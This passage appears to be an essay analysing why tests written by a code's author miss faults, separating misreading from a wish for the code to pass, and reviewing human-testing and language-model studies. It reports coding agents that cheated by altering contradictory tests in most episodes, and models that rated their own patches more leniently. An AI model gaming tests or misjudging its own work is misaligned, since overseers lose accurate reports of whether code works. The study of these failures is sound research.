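A tester who writes down expected outputs does by hand, for a few inputs, what a second version of the program would do for every input. According to Knight and Leveson, some advocates of writing two programs proposed running both on many inputs and assuming that the output was correct wherever the two programs agreed, because working out correct answers by hand took a lot of work.

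In the example where 2% of inputs each defeat half of all versions, suppose a second person supplies the expected output for an input on which a program fails. Since that input defeats half of all versions, the second person will be wrong half the time, and the test could miss the fault that often. If mistakes were independent, the second person would be wrong only 1% of the time, and the test would catch the fault 99% of the time. Eckhardt and Lee's formula doesn't cover authors who test their own code, because the code and the tests don't come from two separate draws. An author who still misreads the requirement when writing the tests will put the same mistake in the expected output every time.

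The comparison probably overstates how often a separate tester would miss a fault. A wrong answer passes a test only if the expected output is the same wrong answer, and two people can be wrong in different ways. Joseph raised a similar point against Knight and Leveson, who counted a joint failure whenever two versions both failed, even if their errors differed. This makes little difference in the discount example, since anyone who gets the price of 50 items wrong will probably say $100. It matters more for programs whose output can be wrong in many ways.

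Testers also choose their inputs, whereas Eckhardt and Lee average over the inputs that arise in use. A tester who tests boundary values will find far more of the hard inputs, which helps if the tester knows the correct output for them.

Writing a general rule is also a different task from working out one answer. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, an extension of Eckhardt and Lee's model, shows that versions developed by different methods are less likely to fail together. A tester who draws three points on paper can see that they lie on a line without thinking about angles, and so avoids the programmers' mistake. Working out what a customer with 50 items should pay might make an author reread the shop's rule.

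But Knight and Leveson thought that errors common among programmers would also be common among people who write test data. They cite a 1988 study by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson, which used eight versions of a program and found that extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made versions fail together. This study is more relevant than the 27-version experiment to whether code and tests repeat one misreading, though hard inputs could produce the same result without any misreading.

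### A false belief placed in the prompt

When a language model writes the tests, researchers can put a false belief into its instructions and see how the tests change. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Trap*, did this for systems that generate many candidate programs and use model-written tests to choose between them. They ran Qwen2.5-Coder at three sizes (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters), DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and GPT-4o-mini on programming problems from HumanEval+, MBPP and LiveCodeBench.

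Each task came in three versions. The first had the original description, the second added a true but irrelevant sentence, and the third added a false premise, such as that the input list is sorted. All three versions used the same hidden tests to decide whether a program was correct. For each version, the model wrote 64 candidate programs, and a model working from the same description wrote tests. The system then picked the candidate that passed the largest share of those tests.

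The false premise made the chosen program less likely to be correct in all 11 combinations of model and task collection, by 8.4 percentage points on average. This happened partly because the candidates were worse and partly because the tests led the system to choose badly among them. For the largest Qwen model on HumanEval+, 84% of the tasks still had at least one correct program among the 64 candidates, but the system chose a correct one on only 72%. It therefore passed over an available correct program on 12% of tasks, compared with 4.7% when it had the original description.

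To find out why, He and colleagues looked at the tests that gave the program a list, and counted how many used an unsorted one. An unsorted list contradicts the premise, so it can reveal a program that works only on sorted lists. The results on HumanEval+ were:

| Model writing the tests | Original description | Irrelevant sentence | False premise | Fall from original (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
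| Qwen 7B | 43.6% | 43.2% | 33.9% | 9.6 |
| Qwen 14B | 42.8% | 42.0% | 29.8% | 12.9 |
| Qwen 32B | 40.6% | 41.8% | 21.8% | 18.9 |

Rounding explains the small mismatches between the shares and the falls. On MBPP the falls were 15.4, 11.8 and 18.7 points. The irrelevant sentence made little difference, so the content of the added sentence mattered, not just its presence. A wish for the code to pass doesn't explain the falls either, because the same models wrote the tests in every condition and only the premise changed.

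In one task, the chosen program treated every number after the first even one in a list as even. None of the tests used a list with an odd number after an even one. The 64 candidates included a correct program that checked every number, but the system didn't choose it.

He and colleagues also measured the false premise's effect on the tests alone. They kept the candidate programs that Qwen 7B had written under the false premise and removed the premise only from the prompt used to write the tests. The share of tasks on which the system passed over a correct program fell by 2.9 percentage points with Qwen 7B writing the tests, 7.9 with Qwen 32B and 4.3 with GPT-4o-mini. The candidates were the same, so the improvement must have come from the tests. The improvement with GPT-4o-mini, which comes from a different developer than the Qwen models, suggests that a false premise in the instructions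 can weaken the tests even when a different model wrote the code.

Writing more tests under the false premise hardly helped. With Qwen 7B, going from 5 tests to 30 left the rate at which correct programs were passed over unchanged on HumanEval+ and cut it by only 2.6 points on MBPP. This is close to what the argument about *m*(*x*) predicts for an author who works harder from the same false belief. He et al. got better results from checks that did not rely on the original tests.

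The experiment also makes missing tests harder to interpret, because a false belief alone made models leave out inputs that would have revealed the error. A tester who thinks that every list is sorted sees no reason to try an unsorted one. A missing test for 50 items, which looked like weak evidence that the author wanted the code to pass, could therefore also come from a misreading. He and colleagues counted inputs and didn't measure how often the models also wrote down wrong expected outputs.

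All five models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and stronger models might behave differently. On MBPP, passed-over correct programs increased by 14 points for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and by 6 points for the one with 32 billion. But on HumanEval+, the largest Qwen model lost the most unsorted lists. Perhaps larger models are better at solving the task despite the premise, but are also more influenced by the prompt.

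A bigger limitation is that the researchers planted the premise. A model that reads "the list is sorted" in its instructions has some reason to believe it, and a human tester might skip unsorted lists too. The experiment shows that a false belief, once present, affects both code and tests. It doesn't show how often models form such beliefs from an accurate description, and He and colleagues don't claim to measure how common false premises are in practice. A planted sentence is also easy to remove, but there is no such sentence to remove if a model tends to misread "50 or more".

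### Mistakes that models make without help

In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied tests that models wrote from unaltered problem descriptions. They collected 1,840 programming contest problems, averaging 37 incorrect human solutions each, and had DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen2.5 models write 50 tests per problem. Many tests had wrong expected outputs. The tests often caught fewer than 60% of the incorrect solutions, and caught every known incorrect solution on fewer than 10% of the problems.

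The models' programs passed these tests easily, and for problems from the contest site AtCoder, they did much better on the models' tests than on the official ones. Ma and colleagues conclude that model-written tests contain the same errors as the models' programs. But weak tests could produce the same gap, since any program does better on easier tests. The tests with wrong expected outputs are stronger evidence, because a program can pass them only by giving the same wrong answers. The best evidence would come from comparing how often the models' programs and incorrect programs written by people pass those tests.

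Ma and colleagues also compared the mistakes that models and people make. In a statistical map of the errors, the models' errors formed tight clusters while the human errors were spread widely. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, *t*(*x*) would vary more for models than for people, with many model-written programs failing on the same few inputs. Tests built mainly from model-generated data also missed human-written bugs much more often than model-written ones. This makes sense if the tests concentrate on the kinds of failure that models typically produce, though it would be surprising if models couldn't detect their own mistakes. So tests that mirror a model's errors don't necessarily miss them, and the comparison doesn't establish how often code and tests share one misreading.

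The clusters also don't show how often two different models make the same mistake. The human solutions came from many people, while the three models that Ma and colleagues used to write tests came from only two developers. If the programs behind the map came from a similarly narrow group, that would explain some of the clustering. Measuring shared mistakes directly would mean taking the inputs on which one model's program fails and counting how often another model's program gives the same wrong answer.

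The question matters more now that models make it easy to write many versions of a program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people have started experimenting with this again. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) describes a method that compares model-written tests with candidate programs and discards those that fail the comparison, using agreement in place of a known correct answer. This can remove tests that are wrong in unusual ways. But if most of the candidates charge full price for 50 items, the method will favor a test that expects full price over one that expects the discount.

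Models also miss mistakes in code they didn't write. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, asked eight models to judge whether functions matched their descriptions. The functions came from the same eight models and from human programmers, so each judge had written only a small part of the code. GPT-4-turbo, the best judge overall, accepted half of the incorrect Java functions. Attachment to its own code can't explain most of those errors. It may have misread the descriptions the same way as whoever wrote the code, but it may also have been a poor judge of code, since it rejected 28% of the correct functions.

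There is also evidence that models don't always repeat their mistakes. *Validating LLM-Generated Programs with Metamorphic Prompt Testing* (2024) tested a method that rewords a request several times, has a model write a program for each wording, and compares what the programs do. On HumanEval, the method caught 75% of the incorrect programs that GPT-4 wrote and wrongly flagged 8.6% of the correct ones. It can catch an incorrect program only when the programs behave differently, so in those cases GPT-4 didn't make the same mistake under every wording.

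Many of GPT-4's errors were therefore random or depended on the wording, so a second attempt had a fair chance of exposing them. The quarter that the method missed may include errors that GPT-4 made consistently, although some could have been missed because the comparison never used an input that would reveal them. HumanEval's problems are also short and fairly precise, which leaves less room for misreading than a request like "discount for bulk orders (50+)".

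## How an experiment could tell the two causes apart

Counting the faulty programs that pass their authors' tests can't show why they pass, because a careful author who has misread the requirement can miss nearly the same number of faults as an author who avoids awkward inputs.

### Two routes to the same catch rate

Take a program with one fault. Let *r* be the chance that the author's test suite contains a revealing input, and *s* the chance that the expected output for that input repeats the code's error. (This *r* is a single number, unlike the function *r*(*x*) used earlier for what the requirement demands.) The suite catches the fault if it contains a revealing input and the expected output doesn't repeat the error, so

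P(catch) = *r* × (1 − *s*).

Suppose misreaders test thoroughly but often write down the wrong answer, with *r* = 0.8 and *s* = 0.7. Authors who want their code to pass avoid awkward inputs but usually know the right answers, with *r* = 0.35 and *s* = 0.3. If each group tests 1,000 faulty programs, the results are:

| Result | Misreaders | Motivated authors |
|---|---|---|
| No revealing input, fault missed | 200 | 650 |
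| Revealing input, but the expected output repeats the error | 560 | 105 |
| Fault caught | 240 | 245 |

The two groups' catch rates are 0.24 and 0.245. By the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need more than 100,000 programs per group to tell those rates apart, and would still not know the cause. But wrong expected outputs account for 74% of the misreaders' false passes and only 14% of the motivated authors'.

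So it helps to measure *r* and *s* separately, which a researcher can do using a correct version of the program. Konstantinou and colleagues count how often tests trigger a fault and how often they detect it. The share of faults triggered estimates *r*, and the share detected divided by the share triggered estimates 1 − *s*. If tests trigger 80% of faults and detect 24%, then *s* is about 0.7. This estimate is slightly high, because a test whose expected output is wrong in some other way also triggers the fault without detecting it.

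The model leaves out such answers and what the author does after a test fails. A motivated author may "correct" a good test. The model also assumes that each suite has only one revealing input. If a suite has three, and the author makes a separate random mistake on each 70% of the time, all three expected outputs repeat the error about 34% of the time (0.7³), so the suite catches the fault 66% of the time. If the 70% is instead the chance of a misreading, the author gets all three wrong together, and the suite still catches the fault only 30% of the time. Extra revealing inputs therefore help a careless author much more than a misreader.

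To find the cause, a researcher has to change the author's stake or understanding and see what happens to the tests. Measuring *r* and *s* separately isn't enough. A motivated author can raise *s* by copying from the code or choosing a convenient reading of a vague request, and a misreading can lower *r*, as when models told that every list was sorted tried fewer unsorted lists.

### The same dispute in psychology

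Psychologists faced this problem in the 1970s with the self-serving bias, people's tendency to take credit for their successes and blame their failures on luck or other people. A desire to protect self-esteem could explain the bias, but Dale Miller and Michael Ross argued in 1975 that most of the evidence could be explained without that motive. As Anderson and Slusher (1986) summarise the argument in *Relocating Motivational Effects*, people usually expect to succeed, and they are more likely to attribute an outcome to themselves if they expected it.

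*Exploring Causes of the Self-serving Bias* (Shepperd, Malone and Sweeny, 2008) illustrates a related argument with a boy who asks a girl for a date. He rehearses what to say and wears his best shirt, so if she accepts, he naturally credits his efforts. If she turns him down after he has tried several approaches, he may reasonably conclude that he isn't the problem. Similarly, a programmer with a good record could accept a pass without question but suspect the test when the code fails, as would an author who wants the code to pass.

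The expectation account also makes its own prediction that people who expect to fail will blame themselves when they do and attribute success to something external. *Attributing the causes of group performance* credits this prediction to the psychologist Daryl Bem. Shepperd and colleagues report some support for it, finding that people with negative expectations show less self-serving bias and sometimes the reverse. In several early studies men showed more of the bias than women, but when researchers chose tasks on which women expected to do well and men expected to do badly, women showed more. Expectations clearly matter, but these results don't rule out motives.

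In 1982 Philip Tetlock and Ariel Levi argued that the existing experiments couldn't settle the question because, in Kunda's summary, researchers could construct both kinds of explanation for any result. According to Kruglanski (2001), in *Motivation and Social Cognition*, they also said that better evidence would show effects only a motive predicts, such as physical arousal or bad feelings when people meet unwelcome information, or differences in how long they persist and what they attend to. Kruglanski thinks later research supplied this evidence, and notes that Miller and Ross themselves, working separately, produced some of the most compelling evidence that motivational biases are real.

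One approach was to vary the stake while keeping everything else the same. In a 1976 experiment by Miller, described by Shepperd and colleagues, people showed more self-serving bias about their results on a test when they heard that it was well validated than when they heard that it was new and of unknown validity. If people expected to do equally well under both descriptions, expectation can't explain the difference. But a score on a validated test is also better evidence of ability, so the description may have changed what people could reasonably conclude as well as how much they cared.

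Anderson and Slusher followed another of Tetlock and Levi's suggestions and modelled the steps of the judgement instead of treating motive and reasoning as rival explanations. They proposed that motives affect which knowledge people bring to a problem, and that people then reason from it in the ordinary way. In three experiments, a standard method of making people care about a result changed which beliefs about themselves they considered relevant. That change in relevant beliefs produced the self-serving pattern even in observers who had no stake in the result.

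If testing works the same way, removing the stake after authors have chosen their inputs won't help. Suppose a motivated author picks orders of 10 and 100 items and asks a neutral colleague for the expected prices. The colleague gets both right, but neither test reveals the fault at 50 items. An experiment on testing should therefore set the stake before authors choose their inputs.

Shepperd and colleagues write that researchers have come to see motivation versus cognition as a false dichotomy, since motives influence what people look for and remember. The narrower question about testing is still worth asking because different changes address the two causes. Rewriting the shop's request can lead someone who misread it to expect the right output for 50 items, but it does much less for someone who understood the request and left out the 50-item test.

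### What each cause predicts

The table gives the predictions for five changes a researcher could make. The last column rates how informative each result would be for a language model.

| Change | If the author wants the code to pass | If the author misread the requirement | Value for a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the stake | More revealing inputs | No change | Weak if done through the prompt |
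| Pay for failures found | More revealing inputs, more faults caught | More tests, but the same wrong expected outputs | Weak if done through the prompt |
| Give the same wording to a new author | More faults caught | Same error, if the wording invites it | Fairly good in a fresh context |
| Correct the wording | Little change | Correct expected outputs, more faults caught | Good |
| Ask whether the code meets the requirement | "No" if aware of the problem, "yes" if self-deceived | A sincere "yes" | Weak |

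A tester who is paid for each failure can earn money by writing wrong expected outputs, which even correct code would fail. The researcher therefore needs to run every suite on a correct program too and count the false alarms. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) does this and also counts the bugs caught. The researcher should pay testers only after testing is over, because telling a tester who misread the requirement which failures count would reveal the correct reading.

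Removing the stake is hard with a model, because a prompt that describes a reward may not affect the model as a real reward affects a person. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four studies of political opinion with ten models. One of the original studies had told some people that they would later have to justify their party affiliation, which pushed their opinions towards their party's. Across the conditions of the four studies, the models' average opinions never correlated strongly with people's. The models were mostly small or old, several declined to answer too often for a fair comparison, and forming political opinions is very different from testing code. Still, if a prompt about rewards doesn't change a model's tests, the model may have no tendency to test its own code leniently, or the prompt may not have affected that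 tendency.

When a prompt about pressure has an effect, its size can depend on where the prompt appears. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave seven models a questionnaire that measures impatience through choices between money now and more money later. A sentence about being under pressure raised measured impatience 2.8-fold in a fresh conversation and 12.6-fold when it followed the model's earlier answers. They interpret this as a response to conversational cues rather than a stable trait.

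Authors may also want code to pass because it is their own. Researchers can change whether code appears to be a model's own by relabelling it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models judged patches more correct when these were presented as their own. A model might also prefer code it really did write, but researchers would then have to work out whether it favours the code for being its own or because it likes that style of code.

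*Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) shows how to do this. Two models judge the same pairs of solutions, one by each model. If both favor the first model's solutions, that shared preference cancels out when the researchers subtract one model's rate of choosing them from the other's. The difference is the two models' combined preference for their own work. A third model then judges the same pairs, and its choices show how much of that preference comes from each of the two. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly preferred its own solutions, and that preference disappeared after the researchers removed comments and type annotations and renamed local variables.

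Restyling could have this effect either because Claude Haiku liked its own style or because it no longer recognised its own code. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found that restyling code made two Llama models worse at recognising their own solutions and better at judging. But when Barkhordar and Thapa showed models a single solution and asked whether they had written it, the models scored 49–58% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. Since the models barely recognised their own code to begin with, Claude Haiku more likely preferred its code because it liked the style.

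Giving the same wording of the requirement to a new author is most informative when the new author makes the same mistake, because a wish for the original code to pass can't explain it. If the new author catches the fault, the original author may have wanted the code to pass, or may have misread the requirement just that once. With models, a fresh context of the same model may repeat a habitual misreading, so a different model makes a useful comparison.

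Correcting the requirement's wording is the most direct check on misreading, and it works as well for models as for people. The correction can also affect an author who wants the code to pass, because clearer wording leaves less room for a convenient interpretation. The result is easiest to interpret when authors use the same inputs before and after the correction and only the expected outputs change.

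Asking authors whether their code meets the requirement works only if they know and are willing to say. A "no", such as o3's admissions that its programs didn't do what the user wanted, is good evidence that the author didn't misread the requirement. A "yes" does little to separate the two causes, because the author may have misread the requirement or may be unwilling to admit that the code fails it. Models' general statements about themselves are even less useful. GPT-5.6 Sol never endorsed a shortcut in Ozer and Nti's workplace dilemmas, but it cheated in 86% of their coding episodes.

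Researchers don't have to rely on what a model reports about itself. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) compares a model's answers and internal activations (the numbers it computes along the way) on the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint suggesting a particular answer. Researchers could run a similar check for testing by asking a model for the price of 50 items with and without a hint that the answer is $100. If the answer changes only when the hint is there, the model can probably read the request correctly.

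### Crossing reward with wording

An experiment that changes both the reward and the wording could measure each effect and show how they combine. Suppose the shop intends an order of exactly 50 items to get the discount:

1. Half of the authors read "orders of 50 items or more get 10% off". The other half read "10% off once an order passes 50 items", which misleads them about what the shop intends.
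2. Within each half, some authors get a flat fee and the others get a bonus if the program passes the tests they write. They learn this before they read the request.
3. Every author tests the same program, which contains `> 50`.
4. The researcher runs each suite on the faulty program and on a correct one, and measures *r*, *s* and the rate of false alarms.

The experimenter has to supply the faulty program because authors who read the clear wording would mostly write correct code, leaving no fault for their tests to find. With a model, the experimenter can insert the faulty program into the conversation as if the model had written it. People would notice that the code wasn't theirs, but they could complete a half-written program that already contains the fault. All four groups need the same view of the code while writing tests, because Konstantinou and colleagues found that tests written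 after faulty code catch fewer faults.

To see what the results might look like, suppose that with a flat fee and clear wording *r* is 0.8 and *s* is 0.1. If the bonus has an effect, it lowers *r* to 0.35. If the misleading wording has an effect, it raises *s* to 0.7. The share of faults caught would then be:

| Pay | Wording | Only the bonus matters | Only the wording matters | Both matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
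| Flat fee | Clear | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| Bonus for passing | Clear | 31.5% | 72% | 31.5% |
| Flat fee | Misleading | 72% | 24% | 24% |
| Bonus for passing | Misleading | 31.5% | 24% | 10.5% |

The bonus lowers *r* by the same amount under both wordings, and under both, authors catch about 44% as many faults with it as without it. Comparing percentage points in the last column could mislead a researcher, because the bonus lowers the catch rate by 40.5 points under clear wording but only 13.5 under misleading wording. This makes the bonus seem to matter less to people who have misread the request. If the causes reinforced each other, for instance because the bonus made authors more willing to accept the misleading reading, the catch rate in the bottom row would fall below 10.5%.

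The experiment also can't show which cause is more common in ordinary work, because the researcher chooses the size of the bonus and how misleading the wording is. A larger bonus might change which cause has the larger effect. To estimate how common each cause is, researchers could collect false passes from real projects, have the authors write the tests again with either the wording corrected or the stake removed, and count how many faults each change exposes. Some authors would find more faults just from having a second try, so another group should repeat the task with nothing changed.

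No published study appears to independently vary a reward for passing and misleading wording when authors test their own code, though the older literature on human testers may contain one. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) uses a two-by-two design on coding agents, but it varies whether they have a tool for reporting faulty tests and whether they have a written policy against cheating. It uses nine problems whose tests are wrong or reject valid answers. *EvilGenie* (2025), the benchmark that supplied the problems, warns that results from so few problems are noisy. It also notes that it may be desirable for an agent to "fix" a test so that the test accepts all correct answers.

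Ozer and Nti's study comes closer. Like ImpossibleBench, it used coding tasks with tests that contradicted the specification. There were 20 small Python tasks, and one test in five was contradictory. The instructions told agents to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also said that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. To add pressure, some prompts also said that the agent had failed repeatedly or faced shutdown. Two Claude models never cheated in the main run of 600 episodes, while GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 86%, 69% and 65% of theirs. The effect of pressure was not statistically significant after Ozer and Nti corrected for the number of comparisons.

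They then ran 280 more episodes with seven models and added one sentence saying that the specification takes priority if a test contradicts it. Cheating fell to zero. Since pressure made no clear difference but the added sentence stopped the cheating, the models may have misunderstood which instruction the user cared about more. The three models that cheated in the main run recognised the conflict in their reasoning 95% of the time, so they hadn't misread the specification itself.

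But the extra sentence may also have changed the reward. Until then, the only stated way to have the task accepted was to pass every test, and the new sentence suggested that an honest solution would be acceptable even if it failed one. Every pressure condition kept the reward for passing, so the study has no group without it. Ozer and Nti also supplied the tests. The full experiment would have the models write their own tests and would vary whether acceptance depends on passing them.

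## What happens to the tests when the model can see its own code

A language model may also write bad tests without wanting the code to pass or misreading the requirement. Suppose it correctly reads "orders of 50 items or more get 10% off" but writes `> 50` by mistake. When it then writes a test for an order of 50 items, both the requirement and the code are in its context. If it works out the expected price by following the code, it leaves out the discount and the test passes, though it would have given the right price before the code existed.

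Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, give an example from a Java library. The `equals` method should report whether two pieces of text have the same contents. A buggy version returns false when one is an ordinary string and the other is a `StringBuilder`, another Java type that holds text. The researchers gave the same model each version with the same prompt template. After seeing the correct version, the model wrote a test that expected "abc" to equal a `StringBuilder` containing "abc". After seeing the buggy version, it wrote a test with the same input but expected the two to be unequal.

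Both tests use an input that exposes the bug, and they differ only in the expected output. Both versions of the code came from the library, so the model's bias toward its own work can't explain the difference. The prompt contained the code and the surrounding class but no separate description of the requirement, so the model had little else from which to work out the expected output. It would be more worrying if models copied from faulty code even when the prompt also included a correct description.

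### Adding a correct description

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, had 11 models write tests for three collections of programming tasks. The models worked from the task description, from code, or from both, and the code was either a correct program or an incorrect one that a model had written. When the models saw the description and correct code, 73.9% of their tests were right, meaning that a correct program would pass them, compared with 47.1% when they saw the same description and incorrect code.

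The effect on finding bugs was smaller. A suite with many wrong tests can still catch a bug if it has one good test. Averaged over the three collections, tests written from the description alone caught 69% of the incorrect programs. Adding the incorrect program to the prompt reduced this to 63%, and showing the incorrect program without the description reduced it to 42%, so including the description prevented most of the drop.

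Huang and colleagues picked their incorrect programs at random from the models' failed attempts, so many of the bugs were probably easy to expose. Copying the code's errors into the tests should do more damage when few inputs reveal the bug, because the suite then has few chances to pair one of those inputs with the correct output.

### Tests written with and without the faulty program

Konstantinou and colleagues studied harder faults with newer models in July 2026. They used Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini. They collected the faulty programs as follows:

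1. The models wrote ten programs for each task in three Python benchmarks: HumanEval+ (164 tasks), MBPP (974 introductory tasks) and BigCodeBench (1,140 harder tasks, many of which need external libraries). A high randomness setting made the ten attempts vary.
2. The researchers ran each program on the benchmark's own tests. They kept programs that returned a wrong output on at least one test, and discarded those that crashed.
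3. They discarded programs that failed more than half of the tests, since almost any test suite would catch these.
4. If a task still had several faulty programs, they kept the one that failed the fewest tests.

The models then wrote tests for these programs. They could repair tests that didn't compile, but the procedure didn't require them to change tests that failed. Many test-writing tools instead revise a test until it passes, which would force a model testing a faulty program to copy the program's errors into the test.

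The main comparison imitated an ordinary coding session. The conversation contained the task description, the faulty program as the model's reply, and then a request for tests. Tests written this way detected about 14% of the faults. When the model saw only the description in a fresh context, its tests detected about 25%. Each of the five models did better in the fresh context by a statistically significant margin.

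In another condition, the model saw the description and the faulty program in a single prompt, without an earlier conversation that made it appear to have written the program. The table shows how many percentage points the detection rate fell in each condition, compared with tests written from the description alone.

| Model | Faulty program included in the prompt | Faulty program shown as the model's earlier reply |
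|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 15.2 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.7 | 7.9 |
| Simple average | 13.2 | 12.7 |

(The paper gives 11.7 as the average for the last column, but the five figures average 12.7.)

The falls are about the same size in both columns. Two models did slightly worse when the program appeared as their own reply, and three did slightly better. If the models tested code less strictly because it was their own, the falls should be clearly larger in the last column. The harm seems to come mostly from seeing the faulty code.

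When the models saw the faulty program without the description, detection fell by 15.1 points. Adding the description, which correctly stated the requirement that the code violated, recovered only 1.9 of those points, and the improvement was not statistically significant for any model. The description recovered most of the loss in Huang and colleagues' study, perhaps because the faults there were easier to detect.

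### Asking the model to think or check

Konstantinou and colleagues also tried three common ways of getting better answers from a model, showing it the faulty program each time. In the first, the model summarised the code before writing tests. In the second, chain-of-thought prompting, it reasoned about the expected behaviour and listed the cases worth testing. In the third, chain-of-verification, it wrote tests and then answered questions intended to expose mistakes in them.

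None of the three methods closed the gap. Simply showing the model both the description and the code had lowered fault detection by 13.2 points compared with tests written from the description alone. With summarising, detection was 15.5 points lower, and with the other two methods it was about 13 to 14 points lower. Using chain-of-verification, Claude Haiku wrote 7,789 tests, compared with 4,374 from the description alone, but its detection rate was still 7.6 points lower.

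Summarising may fail because an accurate summary of a faulty program includes the fault. The pricing code discounts orders of more than 50 items, so a test based on its summary would expect full price for 50. In the chain-of-thought prompt, the researchers asked about the expected behaviour "of the implementation", which may also have led the model to reason from the code. They didn't try these techniques with the description alone, so it's unclear whether they help a model that can't see the code.

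### Right inputs, wrong answers

Tests written from the description alone detected the most faults but often triggered the fewest. A test can trigger a fault with a revealing input even if its expected output is wrong. So models that saw the faulty program often chose revealing inputs at least as frequently as models that saw only the description, but were more likely to give them wrong expected outputs. In the detection formula, seeing the code mainly raised *s*, the chance that the expected output repeats the error.

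Neither coverage nor the number of tests explains the gap. Average line coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests run, was above 95% for every model, whether it wrote the tests in a fresh context or after the faulty code. GPT-5-mini wrote 1,521 tests from the description alone and 2,086 after the faulty code, but the larger set caught fewer faults. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that when models write tests from buggy code, coverage is a poor indicator of whether the tests will find the bug.

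Seeing the code could plausibly help a model choose test inputs. A program may contain a special case that the description doesn't mention, and a model that sees it can write a test for it. But if the special case is a mistake, the code also gives the model a wrong expected output.

Konstantinou and colleagues say that they didn't directly measure whether the expected outputs were correct. A test that triggers a fault without detecting it might expect what the faulty program returns, which would be copying, or something that neither the faulty nor the correct program returns. Comparing each wrong expected output with the faulty program's output would distinguish the two cases.

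Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) did make this distinction in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*. They call a test *fault-enforcing* if it passes on the faulty program and fails on the correct one, such as a test that expects $100 for 50 items. A test that expects $90 is *fault-revealing*. They took 145 sets of changes to three large Python projects, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and added faults that the projects' existing tests missed. A language model then wrote tests for the changed code. Depending on the project, 8–17% of the tests were fault-enforcing and only 2.4–4.8% were fault-revealing.

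However, the procedure had the model revise each test, up to six times, until it passed on the faulty code. If a test first expected $90, it would fail and the model would have to change it, so the figures don't show how often models copy the code's behavior without that requirement. They are a better estimate of what happens with tools that accept only passing tests. Even after several later changes to the projects, 83–91% of the fault-enforcing tests still passed only on the faulty code, so anyone who fixed the fault would see a test fail.

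### The faults that tests miss even in a fresh context

Out of 100 faulty programs in Konstantinou and colleagues' study, tests written after the code missed about 86, and tests written in a fresh context missed about 75. Hiding the code therefore reduced the number missed by about 11, or roughly one in eight. Copying may still have caused more than an eighth of the false passes. In some cases, a model that saw the code may have chosen an input that exposed the fault but copied the code's wrong answer, while a model in a fresh context didn't choose such an input. Both suites would miss the fault, so the difference between them wouldn't include that copying.

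The other 75 can't come from copying, because the model couldn't see the program. Some could come from a shared misunderstanding. Every task in the sample had been got wrong at least once by a model working from the same description, so the sample favours descriptions that models tend to misread and may misread again in a fresh context.

But a task was included if the model failed it even once in ten attempts. The randomness setting was high, so that failure could have been a slip the model would rarely repeat. The researchers also chose the programs that failed the fewest tests, which favours faults that show up only on unusual inputs. Suppose a fault affects 5% of inputs and a model tests five inputs at random. The suite will miss the fault about 77% of the time (0.95 to the power of 5), even if every expected output is correct. Models don't choose inputs at random and the real faults varied,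 but failing to test the inputs that trigger a fault could by itself account for a miss rate of this size.

The benchmarks may also account for some of the misses. The study treats the reference program as correct, so if a description leaves a case open, a model can interpret it reasonably and still write a test that conflicts with the reference. That test doesn't count as detecting the fault.

A further experiment on MBPP gives some evidence of how much of the loss comes from misreading. The researchers weakened the original descriptions by leaving out details, using vaguer words, or changing the syntax and formatting. Tests written from these weakened descriptions still detected 10.6 to 14.0 points more faults on average than tests written from the original description together with the faulty code. For some models, a weakened description worked better than the original.

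The result doesn't show how much of the 75% is shared misunderstanding. If misreading caused most of the misses, vaguer descriptions might lead to more of them, but the models had written the faulty programs from the original wording, so changing it could also remove whatever had misled them. MBPP's tasks are also simple enough that a model can probably guess what a vague description means.

A better way to find out would be to look at the fresh-context tests whose input could expose the bug but whose expected output is wrong. If those expected outputs usually match what the faulty program returns, the model is repeating its mistake without having seen its first attempt.

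### When the code is the model's own earlier reply

Konstantinou and colleagues' comparison suggests that apparent authorship adds little to the harm from seeing faulty code. *Self-Attribution Bias* (March 2026) points the other way, though it measured how models rate code and not how they test it. The researchers took software issues from SWE-bench that a weaker model had failed to solve, and had models write a patch (a set of code changes) for each. The projects' official tests determined which patches worked. Models then rated the patches for correctness in three settings:

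- In a new conversation, with the patch in the user's message.
- As a follow-up question, with the patch in the model's previous reply.
- In a single reply, in which the model wrote the patch and then rated it.

The researchers measured how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. Their score is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, it scored 0.99 in the new conversation, 0.92 when the patch was in its previous reply, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in one reply. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.99 on GPT-5's patches even when they appeared as its own previous replies. (One passage in the paper attributes the 0.92 and 0.89 to Claude Sonnet 4, but the caption of the figure they come from shows that they belong to GPT-5.)

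GPT-5 became worse at telling its failing patches from its working ones because its ratings of the failing ones rose more. Ratings of the working patches may have risen less partly because they were already high and had less room to rise.

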